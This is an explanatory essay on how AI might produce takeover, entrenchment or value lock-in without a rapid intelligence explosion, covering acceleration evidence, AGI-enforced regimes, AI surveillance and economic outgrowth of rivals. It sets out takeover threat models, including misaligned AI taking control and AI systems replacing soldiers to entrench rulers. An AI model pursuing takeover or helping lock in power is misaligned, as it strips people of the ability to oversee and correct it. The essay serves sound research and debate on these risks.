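# How AI could bring lasting lock-in or takeover without a rapid intelligence explosion

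## The intelligence explosion, takeover and lock-in: what the words mean

An intelligence explosion is a self-accelerating rise in the ability of AI systems. It begins when AI does the research that produces better AI. Each generation of systems then helps build the next, which comes sooner or is a bigger advance. A rapid explosion would last from months to a few years. Many accounts of AI catastrophe depend on a rapid one. In these accounts, a single company, government or AI system gets so far ahead that no one can stop it from shaping the future as it chooses.

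In other accounts, lasting control comes about more slowly. A ruler might use AI to make himself impossible to remove, or people might lose their say over the economy and the state as AI takes over the work of running them. Neither obviously requires AI to improve itself rapidly. To judge these accounts, we need to understand the role of the intelligence explosion in the standard argument, because on a slower route either something else must fill that role or control must be possible without it.

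### The standard argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so the machine could design a better one, and Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that people would then need to invent nothing more, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

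In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what this might mean for power. He asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He argued that much depended on the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. If takeoff lasts days, the leading project will probably finish before the runner-up has started. If it lasts decades, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time. Bostrom also discussed a middle case of months or years, which counts as rapid in the sense used above.

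Joined together, the two men's ideas make a chain:

1. AI automates AI research.
2. Progress in AI accelerates.
3. A small lead in time becomes a large lead in ability.
4. The leader gains a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The leader locks in its own values.

The case for acceleration depends on how fast the number of AI systems doing research could grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold, so the number of AI workers that developers could run grows about 25-fold a year. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little to research. Once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers,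 total effort starts to grow at a rate closer to that of the AI workforce. The essay concludes that a century's worth of technological progress could then happen in less than ten years.

When AI progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a developer further behind in capability. On an index of model capabilities kept by the research group Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a developer six months behind the leader trails by 7 points. If the pace rose tenfold and the developer stayed six months behind, it would trail by 70 points, or five years of progress at the present rate.

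The outcome of the chain depends on who controls the leading system, if anyone does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, separately from takeover by the people who control superintelligence. Aligning the AI removes only the first danger. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, successful alignment leaves power by default with a few dozen people at most. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes them as a "double-digit number" of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

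### What the explosion supplies

The chain gets three things from the explosion. The most obvious is a lead over rivals. Competitors of roughly equal strength can deter one another, form alliances or copy what the leader does. Once one of them has a decisive strategic advantage, none of these responses works.

Elections, budgets and treaty talks run on human schedules, so faster technology leaves less time for each decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century running ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A developer that kept its best systems to itself might also get through much of an intelligence explosion before outsiders knew it had begun.

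AI could also let someone seize power without relying on human helpers. Everyone who has seized a country has needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom could refuse, leak the plan or change sides. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do, could replace the clerks and engineers, and with enough robots perhaps the soldiers. AGI would have this effect even if it took thirty years to arrive. An intelligence explosion would also give one party such a workforce well before anyone else had one, and before laws or habits had adjusted to it.

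Routes to lasting control without an intelligence explosion differ in how many of these things they need. A government that wants to subdue its own citizens does not need a lead over foreign laboratories. If people lose influence through a process that nobody planned, no one needs the advantage of surprise.

### Three readings of "no rapid explosion"

Someone who doubts a rapid intelligence explosion may mean that AI research will never accelerate itself. AI would keep improving as companies added chips and staff, and it might well reach AGI, but better AI would do little to speed up the next advance. A milder version of this doubt allows for a burst of faster progress that soon ends. In either case, a six-month lead would remain about as big an advantage as it is now.

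On another reading, AI research does accelerate itself, but slowly enough for rivals to keep up. What counts as slow depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology by trade, copying, leaks or theft. If progress on the index doubled to 28 points a year and rivals were three months behind, the gap would be 7 points. At today's pace of 14 points a year, with rivals a full year behind, it would be 14. So fast progress with poor security can leave rivals closer together than slow progress with good security. Some people who expect an explosion also take this possibility seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if American companies soon train an AI able to replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model. Several great powers would then hold very capable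 AI, none with a decisive advantage over the others, though each might have an overwhelming one over its own population.

In the last reading, the explosion happens, but only after somebody has seized control or people in general have lost it. The explosion then strengthens whoever is already in charge. This reading is compatible with forecasts that the explosion will come very soon, provided the earlier change of power needs only AI that exists by then.

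The readings call for different evidence. Testing whether AI research accelerates itself requires evidence from inside AI laboratories. Whether rivals can keep up depends largely on security, export controls and the price of chips. To judge whether control might be lost first, researchers need to study how much power AI gives, or could soon give, to the people and institutions that use it.

### Takeover, entrenchment and lock-in

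In a takeover, a group or AI systems gain control over a state or the world, and others can no longer check that control. Entrenchment means making an existing hold on power harder to remove, for years or decades. Lock-in means that some feature of the world will very probably persist for an extremely long time. It is called value lock-in when that feature is the goals or moral views that guide whoever holds power.

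A group can seize a government without escaping others' power to check it. In September 2015 the presidential guard of Burkina Faso arrested the country's interim president and put its own general in charge. The regular army marched on the capital, and within about a week the president was back in office. Because the army could still check the guard, the guard had not completed a takeover by the definition above.

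The Kim family, by contrast, has ruled North Korea since 1948, through three generations. That is a takeover followed by very successful entrenchment, but it is still far from lock-in. The family has had to arrange two successions, either of which might have gone badly, and it relies on officers and guards who grow old and have interests of their own.

Entrenchment can also happen without a takeover. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. The framers meant these rules to be hard to change, and the rules have lasted more than two centuries. They would still lapse if enough judges, officials and voters stopped following them.

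Lock-in may not require anyone to seize power. If every powerful institution came to hold the same moral views and lost the ability to revise them, those views could persist. Some researchers argue that AGI would make stability on that scale technically possible for the first time.

These distinctions are easy to miss in the standard argument, because a decisive strategic advantage accounts for every stage. The leader gains control by outclassing its rivals, keeps control because it has none left, and can then take as long as it likes to make the arrangement permanent. For slower routes, each stage needs its own argument. Showing that AI would make coups easier helps explain how a group might gain power, but not whether the group would still have it ten or ten thousand years later.

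### Where AI research stands in late 2026

AI already does a good deal of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, finish the work researchers give them. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Performance also varies widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. Researchers at OpenAI still complained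 about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, instead measures how much of its research and development AI leads, meaning it does most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

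More delegation need not mean faster progress, since agents could be doing work of little value. The closest outside look at that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

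The finding is important but rather fragile. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Epoch AI's index shows the frontier advancing at a steady pace since September 2024. The two results may be compatible, because METR saw data on unreleased models, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

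Even a true doubling of pace would not amount to an explosion. For that, the feedback from better AI to faster research has to be strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong. In their baseline model AI research raises algorithmic efficiency: the less computing power it takes to train a model of given ability, the higher the efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself, with the number of researchers and the stock of chips unchanged, when

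a + (b × c) > 1

Each letter stands for an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Here *a* is the effect of existing efficiency on the discovery of further improvements, *b* is the effect of AI capability on that discovery, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on capability. At exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. Below 1, growth slows unless someone keeps adding people or chips. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* has been well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. An explosion in AI therefore needs a strong feedback loop through *b* and *c*, so Good was too confident when he wrote "unquestionably".

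That loop can weaken as it runs. If AI lacks research taste, human researchers become the bottleneck. Experiments also need chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. They also distinguish narrow ability at improving algorithms from broad ability at economically useful work. The narrow ability could accelerate without the broad one. The standard chain leaves out this possibility. A laboratory with superb algorithms but no comparable edge in weapons, persuasion or industry would have a large lead in AI without a decisive strategic advantage.

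Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They put the actual effect since coding agents came out at roughly 9%, but they say the figure has been rising and they cannot rule out crossing the threshold soon. Their paper dates from mid-September, seven weeks before METR's assessment. The two results are compatible, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain an explosion can still make research considerably faster. The claim that AI does nothing to speed up AI research has become hard to defend, but this calibration still supports the milder claim that the speed-up will fade.

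Many forecasters now expect it to do the opposite. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI has raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather have on its own than the best human research team without AI, will likely arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months, and that there are many sceptics. The futurist Ramez Naam had argued the sceptical case in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

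The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the estimate to roughly 75%. As late as August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer for November, and they have not settled on why the model was wrong. They name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change, so a large shift in forecasts depends heavily on data from one company, much of it secret. Dismissing the new dates for that reason would be rash, but so would planning only for them. Slower routes to lasting control could take the place of a rapid explosion if it stalls, or come before it if power changes hands first. Considering these routes does not imply a forecast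 that a rapid explosion won't happen.

Lifland and colleagues' dates apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic have called for one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models' abilities and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but saw three drawbacks in Pachocki's main measure, which is how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry on 12 September to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown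 calls* that METR, which was partway through its review at the time, found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

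## What would make a set of values last

A regime with a 1% chance of falling in any given year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. For lock-in, the yearly risk has to drop close to zero and stay there.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that AGI could bring the risk that low. They argue that once AGI exists:

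1. People could store detailed values far into the future without losing any information.
2. People could build institutions out of AGI systems that would competently pursue those values until something outside stopped them.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could continue for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

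These claims are about what is feasible, not whether anyone will do it. They concern AI of roughly human ability, since superintelligence does not seem important to the argument. Finnveden and colleagues do not expect all of this to be possible as soon as AGI arrives, because the most stable kinds of AI may take longer to develop.

### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves some of what people valued, but not enough to settle new questions. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was an emulation of a human brain or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders. Either would be a computer file, and digital error correction can keep a file intact.

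The simplest method is to keep several copies of every bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03%. With five, it is about 0.001%. Each extra pair of copies cuts the risk roughly thirtyfold.

Real memory is far more reliable than that. Suppose a bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day. Over a billion years, an unprotected bit would have more than a 99% chance of flipping at least once. If a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) were stored in triplicate and the computer reset the copies daily, about two million bits would still go wrong over that time. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit would be about 1 in 10,000. Better error-correcting codes need less extra storage, and similar methods protect calculations as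 well as stored data.

This arithmetic assumes that errors occur independently. An earthquake could destroy five copies in the same building, so an institution would spread them around the world. A software flaw shared by every site, or a coordinated attack, could still destroy them all at once. Somebody also has to keep replacing worn-out machines. Finnveden and colleagues therefore claim only a high baseline of stability, which a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could end. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the claim but says nobody has worked on it explicitly since, so it has had little scrutiny.

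### Getting AI systems to carry the values out

A preserved file of values has an effect only if AI systems act on it, and Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of the argument. Although nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, they think lock-in requires only an easier version of the task, partly because human-level systems would be enough. Without serious rivals to overtake it, an institution could also use slow, expensive methods, such as studying each system's inner workings at length. Its AI systems would not need exactly the founders' values either, because the founders might prefer one slightly imperfect handover to AI over an endless series of human heirs.

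An aligned system might not stay aligned. Human values seem to be spread through a mind's habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AGI is similar, learning about the world could change its values, and error correction would not prevent this because the computer would have made no error. Learning could also change what the system takes a goal to mean. For example, a system told to protect citizens might change its idea of who counts as a citizen.

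Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution can stay faithful to its values even if individual AI systems drift. It could keep the original AI in storage and start a fresh copy for each important decision. Several copies could learn the relevant facts in different ways and debate the answer. The institution could often reset systems doing routine work to a tested state, and it could place those that needed long experience under supervisors with less exposure to whatever might have changed them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares consulting the original AI to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

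An AI restored after ten thousand years would have to learn a great deal before it could judge a case, and what it learned might change its values. Majority votes among copies cancel random changes, but they can't correct a change caused by an argument that persuades every copy. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from such arguments by halting philosophy or, in the extreme case, technological progress as well.

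That answer is fairly convincing for a million years on Earth, where a civilisation could stagnate. A government whose only aim was to preserve a religion might accept stagnation, while one that valued discovery would have to take more risk. A civilisation that stopped progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably remove nearly all internal drift if it wanted to, though they admit they cannot rule out every source.

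### What ended past regimes

No government has lasted anywhere near as long as lock-in would require, which looks like strong evidence against it. Finnveden and colleagues respond by asking what made past governments unstable and whether those causes would still operate.

*Foreign intervention.* Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. AGI by itself does not remove these outside threats. A world government or a single dominant power would, but Finnveden and colleagues assume dominance and do not show how anyone would get it.

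*Ageing and death.* Digital minds would not age, and medicine might stop ageing in people. How much this would help a set of values last is unclear. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they would die of old age, and succession matters most in the few regimes that survive other threats.

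New technologies can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such upheavals would cease at technological maturity, the point at which people have invented every major technology. Before then, a dominant coalition with as many loyal AI workers as it wanted could probably survive them, since a new technology would be unlikely to give a powerless faction enough of an advantage to displace it. An exception is a regime whose values include obeying its people and leaving their beliefs alone. If a new technology led the people to want the regime gone, it would have to give up one of its values.

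*Internal rebellion.* Some governments fall because their own soldiers or police turn on them or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, this could not happen. Others fall because rebels overpower loyal forces. Preventing that requires overwhelming strength and enough surveillance to catch plots early.

At the extreme, Finnveden and colleagues imagine one AI watching each person. In 2022, renting hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Constant surveillance would therefore have cost about $88,000 per person a year, or about seven times the world's economic output for eight billion people. Computing prices have historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so after ten years the yearly cost could be anywhere from under $300 to about $15,000 per person. Far less surveillance might be enough, since a dominant institution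 might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for space without permission.

Natural disasters could also end a regime. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the risk of a natural existential catastrophe this century is about 1 in 10,000. If the risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years. An AI civilisation should have better odds, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

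### AGI, dominance and speed

The parts of the argument rest on different things:

| Premise | AGI | Dominance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing values | Needed only for a mind that can judge new cases | Not needed | Not needed |
| Carrying them out | Needed | Helpful, because it leaves time for careful methods | Not needed, and haste could do harm |
| Preventing rebellion | Needed to replace soldiers and officials | Needed over the regime's own population | Not needed |
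| Preventing outside interference | Not strictly needed | Needed over all rivals, unless defence or a binding agreement keeps them out | Needed only if a rapid lead is the way to dominance |

A regime could also become stable gradually. It might first invest just enough to be secure for a few decades, then use that time to improve its AI systems and decide more precisely what it wants to preserve. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, a world government that is secure for 10 years uses those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on.

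Suppose a regime faces a 10% risk of collapse in its first ten years, and the same risk in each later period, with each period twice as long as the last. It would have a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, or 1.3 million years. That is a high chance for such a fallible regime, but it depends on halving the yearly risk each period. Past regimes had no technology for doing so. Gradual improvements in AI might provide one, even if they took centuries.

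The speed of change affects people's motives. If AGI made technology and politics change very fast, human rulers could face centuries' worth of upheaval in one lifetime. Finnveden and colleagues point out that these rulers might have to make society much more stable just to survive, and that extending that stability could then take little extra effort. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill assumes explosive technological development after AGI, which is why he thinks events within our lifetimes could have permanent effects. He expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to fall by about a third this century. Slower progress would weaken his predictions about timing more than his overall argument, because the same mechanisms could still operate later.

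### Further ways for values to persist

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because an early event can shape the distant future without fixing any one feature of it. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change radically, but which country had become dominant could still affect how good the future turned out to be.

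He describes how a dominant power could align an AGI with a constitution and give it authority over every military and police system. A single country could also do this within its own borders. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, provided each could check that the other's AI systems would enforce it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that such a treaty would stay in force even if both sides came to regret it.

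To illustrate immortal rule, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this might not work well, because people care especially about their own happiness and position, so copies of one man could come into conflict. The regime could rely more safely on an AGI designed to care only about the regime.

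Some of the mechanisms could entrench a democracy's values without anyone seizing power. Once people can design new minds, they may give each generation the moral views that prevail at the time. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing successors this way could halt it. People might also modify themselves. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, and a community might press its members to adopt an unshakeable horror of views it finds offensive. A dictator could go further and design a population that sincerely approved of him, which would make surveillance unnecessary.

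A global concentration of power would remove the pressure that competitors put on a government to change. But a world with several powers could also settle into a fixed pattern if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, where whoever first claimed a star system might be able to hold it indefinitely. Allocating star systems first come, first served would favour the groups that were strongest at the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest.

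### Competition, change and second thoughts

The economist Robin Hanson thinks MacAskill is too quick to infer stable values from immortality. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. He writes that software is also immortal, yet it changes and "consistently rots".

Software can rot without any loss of data, though. A program from 1985 may survive bit for bit and still be useless because the machines and programs around it have changed. Preserved values could have the same problem in a world their authors never imagined. An institution might respond with the fresh copies and debates that Finnveden and colleagues propose, or it might stop the world from changing. Hanson's examples show that a long life is not enough for values to last, which Finnveden and colleagues accept, but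 not that an institution designed to resist change would fail.

Hanson's doubts about dominance are more serious. Immortal beings could go on competing for ever, and he thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could put a single power in charge everywhere: a sudden explosion in one AI's abilities. He considers that unlikely. If he is right, no single global power would impose lock-in without a rapid explosion.

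Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he conceded that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He expects advanced technology to weaken most sources of change, including death, the turnover of generations and governments' poor grasp of what their citizens are doing. Competition between societies seems harder to remove, since advanced governments could still attack or threaten each other.

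MacAskill suggests that competition might end anyway. The first developer of AI that automates science could pull far ahead of everyone else, as in the standard argument. The great powers could instead agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might prove easy to defend. Only the developer's lead depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, so Hanson's objection does not rule out the other two possibilities. Those two are rather speculative, however. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way past them. Easily defended space settlements would likewise keep the peace only as long as no later invention overcame their defences.

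Competition might also produce a lasting result. Karnofsky describes a galaxy populated mainly by the most productive and aggressive digital beings, which outgrew the others. Hanson likewise thinks competition could make the "fittest" values the most common in the long run. Those values could be as hard to displace as any dictator's, even though no ruler would have chosen them.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) observes that human culture changes people's values quickly with or without AI. He also doubts that all influence over our successors must come early, since there may be a long period in which others can react to their behaviour and reward it. This makes early lock-in seem less urgent. But rapid cultural change could also strengthen the motive for lock-in, because people who dislike where culture is heading may want to stop it while they can.

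Rulers might still decide against lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could never revise, and that most people might reach similar values if they thought for long enough. MacAskill agrees that a dictator could give up power or reconsider his views, but he is not hopeful, because a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments and the people who tend to gain such power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic.

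Karnofsky adds that lock-in becomes more likely over time. A society that rejects it can change its mind later, whereas a society that wants it could make it permanent within a few years. Even a 0.1% chance of adopting it each year would become a 63% chance over a thousand years. That calculation doesn't hold if the yearly chance keeps falling, perhaps because a society has protected itself against anyone who would try. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a society safe from every such outcome has probably already stabilised itself to some degree.

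### Whether lock-in is always bad

Some arrangements may be worth making permanent. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights and note that many groups might agree to a permanent ban on weapons able to destroy civilisation. They see promise in an institution that resists every kind of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as change through democratic votes or moral reflection. Building such an institution might take some of the same techniques as building a permanent tyranny, but the two would differ in who could still change the rules and how.

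On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill warned against locking in today's Western values. He said that if the Nazis had won the war, people might now regard the result as moral progress. In a passage in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he recommends pushing for open-minded and exploratory values if lock-in is coming anyway, but he thinks removing the risk would be even better.

Removing the risk of lock-in might itself require some lock-in, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox". Without limits on competition, the ideologies that produced the most military power could suppress all the others. He would therefore protect free speech and political diversity, and he suggests international rules to keep any one country from becoming too populous. Ideally, in his view, humanity would then spend centuries debating what a good society looks like before doing anything irreversible.

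Hanson thinks an authority strong enough to restrain competition for centuries would be a likely cause of lock-in, because it could use the same strength to fix its own values in place. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under competition. Formation Research suggests technical safeguards, including AI systems that stop working after a set time or restart at regular intervals. A restart alone could backfire, since returning an AI to its original goals is one method Finnveden and colleagues propose for preserving values. An expiry date would partly answer Hanson's objection, provided the authority could not extend its own term.

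## Outgrowing rivals through an economic lead

A regime that wanted its values to last would be far safer if no rival were strong enough to interfere. Hanson doubts that any single power could reach that position without a sudden jump in one AI's abilities, but economic growth might offer another way. A country whose economy grew faster than every other for long enough would end up with nearly all of the world's output, without having to attack anyone.

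In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could do this. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop that country.

### How a lead in output could widen

Economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If American output is eight times British output and both grow by 3% a year, the ratio will still be eight in a century. Davidson thinks AGI could make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Today a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could build both, and the extra workers would produce the output to build still more workers. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

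He illustrates the idea with an equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is an economy's initial output, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so bigger economies grow faster.

Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001. Their initial growth rates are 6% and 4% a year.

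| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The follower reaches an output of 60 after eight years and four months, and from then on it repeats the leader's path with exactly that delay. The delay stays the same, but it matters more and more because the leader's economy grows by increasing amounts during it. The equation cannot hold forever, since it gives the leader infinite output after 16 years and eight months. At best it describes growth until the economy reaches some physical limit.

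One country can end up with nearly everything only if growth becomes very fast before it reaches its limit. In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which is a 14-year lead at 3% growth. If both economies eventually double every two years, the same 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times its rival's.

### Trade, copying and allies

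The equation treats each country as self-contained. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If all other countries formed a bloc, it would have the other 75% and would outgrow the United States. With world output at 100 and the same k as before, the American share would fall to 10% within ten years. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output.

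Davidson thinks AI might lift the United States above half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would reach about 72%. The same increase would take China from about 20% to two thirds. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at 8%. A bloc of the United States and its allies looks more promising, since Davidson calculates that it already has more than half. But the rounded shares he gives for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left.

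No country could easily cut itself off from trade, either. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a United States without access to them would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead. If growth were that fast, the lost output would probably not deter a government that badly wanted to dominate.

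The spread of technology to rivals is harder for a leader to deal with. A leading country has to make discoveries, while its followers can copy them, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. AI advances can be copied too. Davidson thinks the mere announcement of OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, made similar systems much easier to build. Buyers of a robot can take it apart, and customers of an AI service can train their own models on its answers.

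AGI might even strengthen the incentive to share. An American company with millions of AI workers would still need factories, raw materials and human manual labor, most of which are in other countries. It might earn the most by having its AI direct the staff of existing German factories. Those factories would then build robots, which would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that made American companies and citizens richer. Competition between American AI companies would make such a ban harder to sustain.

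People may also refuse to join a coalition because they could be left behind later. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of world output. If 51 of them can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a coalition together, that AI might let its members make binding promises, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. National governments do have that power, but it helps only if a single country has more than half of world output.

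Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to block diffusion. He does not know whether anyone would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips so that authoritarian countries fall behind, though a small group that had seized power in a coup might also accept the drawbacks of blocking diffusion.

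### Resources in space

A country with 90% of world output might still lose its lead. Its growth would slow once it reached the limits of technology, and other countries would catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected much of the rest would have an economy that no country confined to Earth could match, even if other countries caught up in technology.

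It is less clear that space would help a country become dominant. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries understood the stakes. To increase its share, it would have to shut latecomers out. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty over celestial bodies, although an already dominant power might ignore it. So the argument from space is mainly about how a country could keep a lead. It has the same weakness as MacAskill's idea of easily defended star systems, because a later invention might favour the attacker.

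### Another explosion in place of the first

Davidson's argument requires an industrial explosion, a self-accelerating process in which output doubles every couple of years or faster, but it does not require AI to improve itself. AGI could arrive after decades of steady work and stay at roughly human level, and output could still be reinvested in robots and factories that produce more growth.

Economic growth would give rivals more chance to respond than a rapid intelligence explosion would. A laboratory might conceal months of progress in software, but factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and foreign governments can see them. No country could conceal an economy that had doubled twice. Rapid growth might therefore produce the overwhelming lead on which the standard argument depends, but without taking rivals by surprise. They could form a trading bloc, steal designs or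 threaten war while they were still strong enough for the threat to be credible.

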